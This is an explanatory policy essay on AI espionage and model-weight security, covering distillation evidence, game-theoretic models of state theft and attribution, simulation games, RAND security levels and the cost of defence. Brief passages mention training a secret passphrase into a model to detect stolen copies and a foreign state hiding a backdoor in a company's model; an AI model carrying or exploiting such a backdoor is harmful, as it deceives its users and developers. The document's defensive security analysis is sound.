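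Insights can stay valuable for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this depends on how soon a better method replaces them and how soon somebody else finds the same one. Some last for weeks and others for years. Competitors can find the same insight surprisingly quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. None of them needed espionage, because competitors who know that something works have a better idea of where to look.

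A spy could add the record of what did not work. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of the computing power they buy for experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A rival's laboratory notes would let them skip some of these experiments. The East German results suggest that developers like these, which are close behind and have good engineers, have the most to gain.

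Espionage seems less likely to displace domestic research in China than it was in East Germany. DeepSeek has invented training and design methods that American researchers study. Chinese developers also compete fiercely with each other, so they have an incentive to keep inventing that state-owned East German factories lacked.

### How much distillation helps

Distillation is easier to study because researchers can do it legally with open models. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's comparison shows that R1's abilities carried over unevenly.

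| Model | Parameters in use at once | Competition maths (AIME) | Standard maths (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small model kept most of R1's skill at standard maths but lost over half of its skill at the harder competition problems and the science questions. Distillation saved computing equal to several times the original training for science and hundreds of times or more for standard maths. Epoch AI's best guess is that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though it calls the evidence patchy. It doubts that this saving makes up for the roughly tenfold difference in computing between the leading American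 companies and their Chinese competitors.

R1 shows its full reasoning, while most American models now show only a summary. Hiding the reasoning probably makes copying harder but does not prevent it. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), models trained on summaries from commercial systems still became meaningfully more capable.

Practitioners mostly describe distillation as a good start. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that the traffic Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, given that his own team used about 20 billion at the same stage of training. He thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. But the best models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts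 at problems, and another model's attempts cannot replace these. A developer at the AI company Zyphra agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), adding that Chinese firms could hire human experts to write the same data but distil because it is cheaper.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the effect is larger. A copier can use an American model to grade its own model's attempts, so distillation also helps with reinforcement learning. CNAS adds that capable firms in a ruthless market would not bother with distillation if they gained nothing from it. That is surely right, but it shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost. Buying answers costs little compared with buying chips, so the benefit could still be small. A direct test would involve training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would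 take hundreds of millions of dollars and data that no outsider has.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Both can be right, because a developer can add its own training to a distilled model. Chinese models have lagged by several months since 2023, which fits the East German pattern, in which copying helps a follower to keep up, but does not show how far behind they would be without copying.

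### Why a state might hold back

Even if theft is cheap, the risk of exposure is one reason a capable state may not steal everything it can reach. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a secret passphrase into a model and later try it on a suspicious rival product, so a state that offered a stolen model to the public could give the developer proof of the theft. The state can avoid this risk by using the model only in secret, but it would then give up most of the commercial benefit.

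Exposure may bring retaliation, such as sanctions or tighter controls on chips. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers. This threat is weaker against a country already under heavy restrictions. East Germany relied on espionage largely because a western trade embargo had closed off the legal routes, and it had little trade left to lose.

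The third reason is that a theft may prompt defences that prevent later thefts. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. Banerjee suggests that a state might get only one chance to steal a leading company's weights, but because security is hard, he would not be surprised if it got many.

Suppose a spy agency can reach a company's weights today. If it copies them now, there is a 30% chance that the company will notice and shut it out. If it waits, there is an 80% chance that its access will last until a better model arrives. Stealing now therefore reduces the agency's expected gain from the later model by 24% of that model's value (0.3 × 0.8), so waiting is better only if the later model is worth more than about four times the present one. These numbers are invented, and fear of retaliation would strengthen the case for waiting.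 But waiting makes sense mainly for a state that expects a much more valuable model soon, such as one that can do AI research, and that trusts its access to last. A company that is visibly tightening its security gives such a state a reason to steal sooner.

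## Are rival states caught in a prisoner's dilemma over theft?

Fear of exposure may make a single state hold back, but getting two rivals to hold back together is harder. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, explained why in a 2013 blog post that compared spying between nations to the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two states each have AI secrets that the other wants, and each must decide whether to steal without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to each state.

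| | B refrains | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A steals** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 5 by stealing and 3 by refraining. If B steals, A gets 1 by stealing and 0 by refraining. A does better by stealing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore steal and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had stolen.

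### Playing more than once

Real rivals deal with each other year after year, so if one state steals now, the other may stop holding back later. How much this matters depends on δ (delta), the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now. A state has a low δ if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

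Suppose each state refrains until it catches the other stealing, and from then on steals in every round. Suppose also that it always catches a thief. A state that refrains for ever gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that steals gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Refraining is at least as good when:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. This threshold is the thief's immediate gain (5 − 3) divided by the difference in payoff between stealing alone and stealing from each other (5 − 1). Most governments would presumably meet this condition, since they care at least half as much about next year as about this one.

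Thieves often get away with it, however. Let q be the chance that the victim both notices a theft and works out who did it. A theft gains the thief 2 points at once (5 − 3). If the victim catches the thief, the thief loses 2 points (3 − 1) in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Refraining is at least as good when the expected loss is no smaller than the gain:

q × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

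So δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). That is 0.8 if the victim catches one theft in four, and about 0.91 if it catches one in ten. Stealing repeatedly does not change the condition, because a thief who isn't caught faces the same gamble in the next round.

### What this implies about attribution

To catch a thief, a victim must both notice the theft and attribute it, so q is the product of two probabilities. If the victim notices half of all thefts and can attribute half of those, q is only 0.25. The law professor Jack Goldsmith writes in *What is the Government's Strategy for the Cyber-exploitation Threat?* that attributing cyber-espionage is slow, uncertain, sometimes impossible and always very difficult to prove in public. Human spies may be no easier to catch, because an insider uses the same systems as an honest employee. According to *AI Security Priorities*, states are trying to get at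 American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by having people apply for remote jobs under false identities.

Developers seem to be much better at catching distillation, as Anthropic's reports suggest, but governments may not agree to call it theft.

Slow detection also weakens restraint. If the victim always finds out, but only n years after the thefts begin, the condition for restraint becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5. A state with a δ of 0.9 would refrain if discovery took six years, but not if it took seven. The NSA's operation against Huawei shows that a delay of several years is realistic.

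Restraint is also harder to sustain when a government believes the AI race will soon be over. A Geopolitical Monitor article that applies the repeated prisoner's dilemma to Chinese hacking of American firms notes that players defect much more often when they think the game is about to end. Suppose a government values next year at 95% of this year, but sees a 20% chance that one side will have won the race for good by then. Its discount factor δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is too low for restraint when the victim catches only one theft in four.

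False alarms make cooperation harder to sustain. A state might, for example, mistake a third party's hack for its rival's work. Suppose the chance that cooperation ends in a given round is 25% if a state steals and 5% if nobody does. The required δ then rises from 0.8 to 0.87, because a state has less reason to protect a relationship that may collapse anyway. If the chance of a false alarm reaches 12.5%, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

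States could choose a milder punishment than stealing for ever. The ACLU and Geopolitical Monitor both favour tit-for-tat, in which a state starts by refraining and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. A state that steals once and then goes back to refraining gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so δ must be at least 2/3 even if every theft is noticed. Tit-for-tat therefore requires more patience than permanent punishment, but it lets both sides return to refraining after a real theft. It handles mistakes badly, because if A wrongly believes that B has stolen and retaliates, B will retaliate in turn, and the two can keep alternating thefts until one of them chooses not to retaliate.

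Better detection can even weaken deterrence when there are several possible thieves, as a mathematical model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows. In one example, Israel and Saudi Arabia can each attack Iran, which retaliates only when it is confident enough about who was responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks 80% of the time when it has the chance, and Saudi Arabia 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. It can no longer be confident enough to retaliate against either country, so both attack whenever they can.

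Reducing false alarms always helps in this model, and so does catching more attacks when the victim can tell who carried them out. The model also implies that attackers who draw little suspicion can hide behind notorious ones. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. American companies and agencies expect AI theft to come from China, so another country could steal from them and leave a trail that points to China.

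### When one side has more to steal

All of this assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual theft, which may be false if one is well ahead. The ACLU conceded that a lasting technological advantage would undermine its argument. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, point out that American industrial secrets could be valuable to China or North Korea even if theirs are not valuable to the United States.

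Suppose the leader's position is worth 6 points and the laggard's is worth 3 if neither steals. The leader gains 1 by stealing and loses 4 if the laggard steals from it. The laggard gains 3 by stealing and loses 1 if the leader steals from it.

| | Leader gets | Laggard gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither steals | 6 | 3 |
| Only the leader steals | 7 | 2 |
| Only the laggard steals | 2 | 6 |
| Both steal | 3 | 5 |

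Each state still does better by stealing, whatever the other does. But the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the laggard gets 5 when both steal and only 3 when neither does. The laggard would therefore refuse a ban on theft even if it fully trusted the leader to comply.

The leader could offer the laggard something in return for agreeing to a ban. A ban raises the leader's score by 3 points a round and lowers the laggard's by 2, so both would be better off with a ban if the leader gave the laggard something worth between 2 and 3 points each round. If it gave 2.5, the leader would get 3.5 and the laggard 5.5.

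Such a deal would be fragile. The laggard could gain 3 points by cheating once, and would risk only half a point in each later round (5.5 − 5). It would keep its word only if its discount factor δ were at least 0.86 when the leader caught every theft, or at least 0.96 when the leader caught one in four.

The leader would also have to find suitable compensation. Advanced chips are an obvious choice, but they would help the laggard catch up, and the leader could not take them back once delivered. No compensation can work if each state cares only about its position relative to the other, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other. Goldsmith argued in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011) that concern about relative gains often blocks arms control agreements and would be a particular problem in cybersecurity.

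In model weights, the United States and China look more like this leader and laggard than like two equal rivals. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their leading models' weights, so China would gain very little from an American promise not to steal them. The two countries are more evenly matched in secrets about military AI, but neither is likely to stop spying on the other's armed forces.

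The United States does have some spying to give up. Its government does spy on foreign firms, according to an article in Lawfare. The article quotes Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, who wrote in 1991 that collecting more economic intelligence would mean spying on developed countries, including allies. American officials rule out only stealing to help companies. Another Lawfare article found no legal basis for that distinction, since international law has traditionally left espionage unregulated.

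Washington would therefore give up little by agreeing to a ban on stealing for companies. Goldsmith warned that no rival will offer anything in return for an American promise not to do something the United States is already known not to do. China nevertheless made a pledge of this kind in 2015. Geopolitical Monitor gives much of the credit to the threat of American sanctions while the Chinese economy was slowing. In the example above, a threat could have the same effect as a payment if it reduced the laggard's payoff for mutual theft from 5 to below 3.

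The game would also change if stealing alone became less attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for a similar change to the payoffs in the wider AI race, because racing makes disasters more likely, including for the country that wins. In its revised table of payoffs, a country that races alone gets 3, the same as when neither races. If a lone thief's payoff fell below 3, theft would become an assurance game, and states that trusted each other would not steal. The argument seems weaker for theft than for racing, though, because copying an existing model adds less danger than building a more powerful one.

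### Why states put up with spying

States complain about foreign spies but often do little about them. After Chinese hackers stole the records of millions of American federal employees, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "You have to kind of salute the Chinese", according to The Dispatch. He added that the United States would have done the same. The Obama administration also chose not to retaliate when Russian hackers got into unclassified White House emails, because it regarded this as ordinary espionage.

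States have not tried to ban peacetime spying by treaty either. *Spying for Peace*, a master's paper (Kapp, 2007), gives several reasons. A state that catches no spies cannot tell whether its rival has stopped spying or is hiding its spies better. A state that gave up spying while others continued would be in danger, and neither side would have much reason to expect the agreement to last. Strong states would also lose more than weak ones because they have better spies.

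Kapp's main reason is that spying can keep the peace. A state that can see its rival is not preparing an attack has less reason to attack first. In the arms-control agreements that began with the 1969 talks, the United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to let each other do some monitoring of their weapons.

Kapp's paper leaves out commercial espionage, and the argument about reassurance applies to only part of AI espionage. An American spy in a Chinese laboratory might find out that a feared secret project does not exist, which could prevent a panicked response, but copying the laboratory's model weights would reassure nobody. The same spy or stolen password may give access to both the plans and the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also describes espionage as the first step towards sabotaging a rival's AI project, so a state that finds a spy has reason to fear sabotage as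 well.

Good relations are another reason to overlook spying. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models two governments that each decide how much foreign spying to ignore, while each country's spies decide how much to do. More spying yields more secrets but is more likely to be discovered. A government that discovers spying can say nothing and keep the benefits of good relations, or it can expose the spies, which ends the relationship and the spying on both sides. If good relations are valuable enough, both governments tolerate spying up to an unspoken limit and the spies stay within it.

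Suppose a government that ignores a spy gains 0.4 from good relations, on a scale where the heaviest spying does it 1 unit of harm. In the model, it would tolerate about 67% of the maximum spying if its δ is 0.5, but only 44% if its δ is 0.6. Above about 0.67, the arrangement breaks down because the limit is so low that the spies prefer to take everything at once and be expelled. Patience makes tolerance harder to sustain in this model, although it makes mutual restraint easier in the theft game.

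That result deserves little weight because, in the model, a government gets the benefit of good relations only in rounds when it discovers spying and stays silent. Trade brings benefits every year, whether or not anyone discovers a spy, so patient governments have more reason to tolerate spying than they do in the model.

The more general point, that states overlook more when they have more to lose from a quarrel, is convincing. bin Oslan and Johnson apply it to the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted American aviation firms. In 2017, an engineer from GE Aviation took sensitive material to China at Xu's invitation. American investigators had Xu extradited from Belgium, and in 2021 he became the first extradited Chinese intelligence officer to be convicted in the United States. The United States punished Xu but kept trading with China, a middle course that the model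 does not include. As the two countries trade less in advanced technology, each has less reason to ignore the other's thefts.

A victim may also keep quiet because it cannot hurt the thief. In the model of Edwards and colleagues, the attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame. Suppose the victim gains 2 by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses 4 by blaming an invulnerable one, and loses 1 by doing nothing. If v is the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, blaming is better when 2v − 4(1 − v) > −1, that is, when v is above 50%. If public anger raises the loss from doing nothing to 3, blaming is better once v is above about 17%. A government may therefore accuse a thief because voters expect it to, even if it doubts that the accusation will change anything.

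For the same reason, Edwards and colleagues doubt that better attribution is enough to deter attacks. An attacker with nothing to fear will attack even if everyone knows it is responsible, and mutual restraint is stable only if both sides are vulnerable. In the theft game, a higher q helps only because getting caught harms the thief.

### Theft in simulation games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that simulates the rivalry. Most sessions had eight to twelve players in four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects, which they could keep secret. A facilitator then decided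 what happened, often by rolling dice.

The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games". Companies stole too, though less than governments did. In one example from the games, the Chinese government bribed Chinese citizens at Western AI companies to hand over research. In another, the American government and Microsoft jointly hacked a secret Tencent project. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

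The players knew more about AI than most people, and many were already worried about its risks. In at least ten sessions, over half of them worked in AI development or governance. They came mainly from universities, training courses, think tanks and AI companies. They also risked nothing by stealing, whereas a real government could face sanctions and a real spy could go to prison.

The finding about theft is based on the impressions of three facilitators rather than a count. They helped design the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper, and had filled in the standard report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules also encouraged theft by giving each team a score for "cyber power", which helped it win.

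The sessions were also short, averaging under five hours. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore can't protect any future cooperation, so nobody has a reason to do it there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. We should therefore expect players who know the game will end by evening to steal more than governments that will have to deal with each other for decades.

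The games show that well-informed people quickly think of theft when they play rivals in an AI race, and they may help officials prepare for it. They cannot show how often real states would steal, or whether a carefully negotiated agreement would hold. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the same games in arguing that an AI race could lead to war and that restraint is in every state's interest. The games illustrate that argument well but add little evidence for it, because the people who designed the rules also decided what happened.

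## Do AI firms spend too little on defence, and why?

Rival states are unlikely to stop stealing each other's AI know-how soon, so its protection depends mostly on the firms that hold it. Outsiders do not know how much those firms spend on security, but there is decent evidence that their defences would not stop a determined state. Even a well-run firm might have economic reasons to leave its defences that weak.

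### What each security level should stop

RAND based its five levels for protecting model weights on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, and a system reaches the level if it can probably stop that kind of attacker. RAND's later scale for insights works the same way.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Some of what it adds |
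|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Not specified | Two-step logins; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Two | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; several people must approve sensitive actions |
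| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Four | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while chips are using them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Eight | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who goes near them |

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but they mount only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5.

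A firm cannot make up for a gap in one kind of defence by spending more on another. If it forgets a copy of the weights on a badly guarded machine, a thief can take that copy, however well the firm guards the others.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a strong state.

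### Where the leading firms stand

There are few estimates of where firms are on this scale, because firms do not want to advertise their weaknesses. One comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that helps AI companies prepare for the highest level. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind the rest (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

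This estimate was one well-placed person's impression from eighteen months ago. Thiergart also runs a project that exists because firms fall short of SL5. But if the estimate was right, a leading intelligence agency could probably have stolen most firms' weights in 2025 with an ordinary operation.

The company Gladstone AI judged the leading labs more harshly in an April 2025 report that drew on unusual access to the developers. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, quotes its description of the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". One of Gladstone's examples is an attack costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, but this is sabotage and so is weak evidence of how easily someone could copy the weights.

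It is clearer that nobody has reached SL5. RAND called it "currently not possible" in 2024. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. In 2026 the task force published a first draft of an SL5 standard, which covers only the measures that take longest to prepare.

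### What SL5 would take

That draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes the same $1 billion attacker as the top level of RAND's scale for insights. To defend against this attacker, a company would build a network with no connection to the outside world. The network would contain smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where the weights may be. Only code that has passed testing may run in an enclave, so researchers could not experiment there. The rooms would block radio signals and generally have no windows, and two authorised people would always have to be present.

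The last line of defence is a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model fills 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled the whole outgoing connection would need 200 days to copy the weights, but the connection could carry over a billion words of text a day. The limit would work even if every alarm failed. It would also make training one model across several sites hard, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted disks.

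A company could not sell access to a model on this network because customers could not reach it. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a developer close to automating AI research, which might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Today's leading firms need paying customers, so for now SL5 would make sense only for a few unreleased models.

The financial cost would be large but affordable. Nevo proposes secure data centres that the American government would own and companies would help to run, at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars. The biggest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres. Nevo expects the whole programme to take two to three years. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to.

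Firms worry more about losing research speed, and nobody has measured that loss well. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that strict compartments would have "prohibitive productivity costs", that American security clearances take too long, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Many of the best researchers are also not American citizens. Brundage gives a 50% slowdown as an example of something no company could accept. With a slowdown of only 25%, a firm with a three-month lead would be level with its rival after a year.

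Brundage nevertheless thinks that firms can protect weights from states at a bearable cost, because weights are huge and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Companies already guard the secret keys behind secure internet connections, even though those keys would be worth billions to a thief and billions of people rely on them every day. Governments could also pay for security research that every developer could use.

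The comparison with keys is encouraging but imperfect, because a key is tiny and can stay in one small device, whereas a popular model's weights are in use on thousands of chips at once. Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equally good one, which is a more modest goal than perfect security. That would deter a state with enough chips to build its own model, but perhaps not one that American export controls have left short of chips.

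### What a firm should spend for its own sake

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard economic model of security spending in 2002. A firm should generally spend only a small fraction of what it expects to lose, according to a summary of the model from their university's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007).

Suppose a firm faces a chance v of a breach that would cost it L, so that its expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z reduces the chance of a breach to v × e^(−kz), where k measures how much protection money buys. The firm wants to minimise its spending plus its remaining expected loss:

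z + vL × e^(−kz)

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss, which happens when kvL × e^(−kz) = 1. The best amount to spend is therefore z = ln(kvL)/k. As a fraction of the expected loss vL, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. The fraction is largest when x is e (about 2.72), where it equals 1/e, or about 37%.

The formula belongs to one of the two broad classes of breach function that Gordon and Loeb studied. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the 37% upper limit holds for both. The best amount to spend is often much lower. If protection is very cheap, a little money removes most of the risk, and if it is very expensive, the firm is better off accepting the risk.

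The 37% limit does not hold for every kind of defence. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) reports that Jan Willemson challenged the figure at a 2006 workshop. The limit can fail when protection does nothing until it is complete. If $900 million would remove an expected loss of $1 billion and any smaller sum would achieve nothing, the firm should spend the $900 million. Defence against the strongest states may be a bit like this, because they need only one way in.

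The more important limitation for AI is that the firm counts only its own losses. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and that the chance of theft is 50% if the developer spends nothing extra. The developer's expected loss is then $1 billion. The table shows what the developer would spend if it counted only its own losses and what it would spend if it counted everyone's, assuming that money buys protection at the rate that makes the 37% limit exact.

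| Losses the developer counts | Best amount to spend | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ($2 billion) | $370 million | 18% |
| Everyone's ($10 billion) | $960 million | 4% |

The developer in this example spends exactly what its shareholders should want, yet this leaves a risk of theft five times as high as the public would choose. The gap does not come from carelessness or short-sightedness. Nevo gives a concrete example of such a gap: if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a company's model to use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

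### When one firm's security depends on another's

Firms also affect each other. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which several parties' efforts can combine to protect something they share:

- **Total effort.** Protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The party with the most to gain for its money tends to do the work while the others free ride.
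- **Weakest link.** Protection depends on whoever does least. Nobody gains by doing more than the least willing party.
- **Best shot.** Protection depends on whoever does most, so one party's success is enough for all.

AI security includes both best-shot and weakest-link cases. A chip that protects weights better is a best-shot case, because once one company pays to develop it, every developer can buy it. A training method that several firms know is a weakest-link case. Weights are somewhere in between. Each firm holds only its own, but a thief who cannot get the best model may be nearly as happy with a rival's that is two months behind.

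In 2003, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described a similar problem among airlines. An airline that screens all its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline that failed to screen it. The more airlines neglect screening, the less any one of them gains by paying for it.

Which game the firms are playing depends on how their efforts combine. In the first example, two firms each decide whether to spend 4 on a defence that is worth 3 to each firm, such as tracking down a hacker group that attacks both.

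| | B spends | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A does not** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each firm does better by not spending, whether the other spends (3 instead of 2) or not (0 instead of −1). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms get 0, although each would get 2 if both spent.

In the second example, the two firms share a secret, and if either leaves it undefended, both lose 6. Defence costs each firm 4.

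| | B defends | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends** | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 10, B loses 6 |
| **A does not** | A loses 6, B loses 10 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

A now wants to defend if B does (losing 4 instead of 6) and to save its money if B does not (losing 6 instead of 10). This is an assurance game, and trust can solve it. If p is the chance that B will defend, A should defend when 4p + 10(1 − p) ≤ 6, that is, when p is at least two thirds.

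Trust gets harder to sustain as the number of firms grows. If five firms share the secret and each decides independently, a firm should defend only if it is at least 90% sure that each of the other four will defend too. A single firm with a reputation for poor security could lead the rest not to defend.

Neither table includes losses to the public. Suppose that in the second example losing the secret also costs the public 20. The total loss without defence is then 32 (6 + 6 + 20), whereas defending the secret would cost 8. That makes cooperation more valuable but does not change what the firms want. If defence costs each firm 7, however, both would rather lose 6 than pay for it, even if they trust each other completely. They would leave the secret unprotected, although spending 14 on defence would prevent losses of 32.

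SL5 is probably a case of this last kind for most models, because it would cost a great deal and most of the benefit would go to people outside the firms.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish policies for handling dangerous models, but Nevo found the security promises in them weak in 2025. For models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not stop criminal syndicates or disloyal staff. It set higher levels, up to SL4, for models that could automate AI research. Nevo also found that OpenAI committed to no specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

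All three leading American developers left themselves a way out in the 2025 versions of these policies:

- **Google DeepMind.** The company described some measures in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.
- **OpenAI.** Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and must say publicly that it is making the change.
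- **Anthropic.** A footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then have to argue for government regulation.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell short. Its policy now separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from the steps it thinks the whole industry should take.

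Conditions like these are reasonable in an assurance game, where a firm gains nothing from its spending if it defends alone. They also fit the worry that a careful firm will lose its lead to a careless one. But the three conditions in the 2025 policies mostly let a firm do less when a rival does less, without obliging it to do more when a rival does more. If each firm follows the least careful one, security will settle at that firm's level.

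Firms also keep the details of their security secret, for good reason, so none can easily tell whether a rival's safeguards match its own. A firm that needs to be two thirds sure of its rival, or 90% sure of each of four rivals, has little evidence to judge by.

### The case that firms already have reason enough

Many people in the industry and in Washington think that firms' own interests make heavy regulation unnecessary. Arnold, who disagrees, says they argue that firms already want to avoid both technical disasters and Chinese dominance. Nevo also accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. A leading model is very expensive to train and is its developer's main product.

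Some of the firms' behaviour supports this. Security staff from the leading developers helped to write the SL5 standard, though no law required them to. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. However, helping to write a standard is much cheaper than meeting it.

A theft may not cost the firm much, which weakens the argument. A company whose weights are stolen still has them and can keep selling access. If a spy agency uses the copy in secret, the company loses no customers. The model will be out of date within a year or so anyway. When somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023, it did Meta so little harm that the company released the next version for anyone to download. Meta earns its money from advertising, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have more to lose, but mainly if the thief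 sold the model to their customers.

Firms may even spend too much on some kinds of defence. Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount* that attackers choose the target that offers the best combination of weakness and value. A firm that improves its own defences therefore sends some attackers to its competitors, who respond by improving theirs. All of them can end up spending more without reducing the total number of attacks.

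That may well be true of criminals who want money from anyone they can rob. It applies less to a state that wants the best AI model, because the state cares a lot about which firm it robs and has the resources to attack several at once.

Whether firms spend too little therefore depends on what they are protecting. Stealing a model already on sale gains the thief perhaps four months to a year, and freely downloadable models are not far behind, so the firm's own incentives may be roughly right. The argument that firms spend too little is much stronger for an unreleased model that could speed up AI research or help to build weapons. The public could lose far more than the firm from its theft, and the facilities needed to protect it take years to build, so a firm that starts building only once it has the model will be too late.

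### How AI changes the cost of attack

AI has made attacks much cheaper. Bono explains that finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them and stealing passwords used to require scarce human skill, but attackers can now do more of each by paying for more computing. According to Thiergart, somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model by May 2025 to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, and models have improved a great deal since.

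RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, so a firm that changes nothing can fall to a lower level as attackers improve. If amateurs can do what used to take a team of professionals, measures that once met SL2 may no longer even meet SL1. RAND warned in 2024 that such changes were likely, but its experts rated only what attackers could do at the time.

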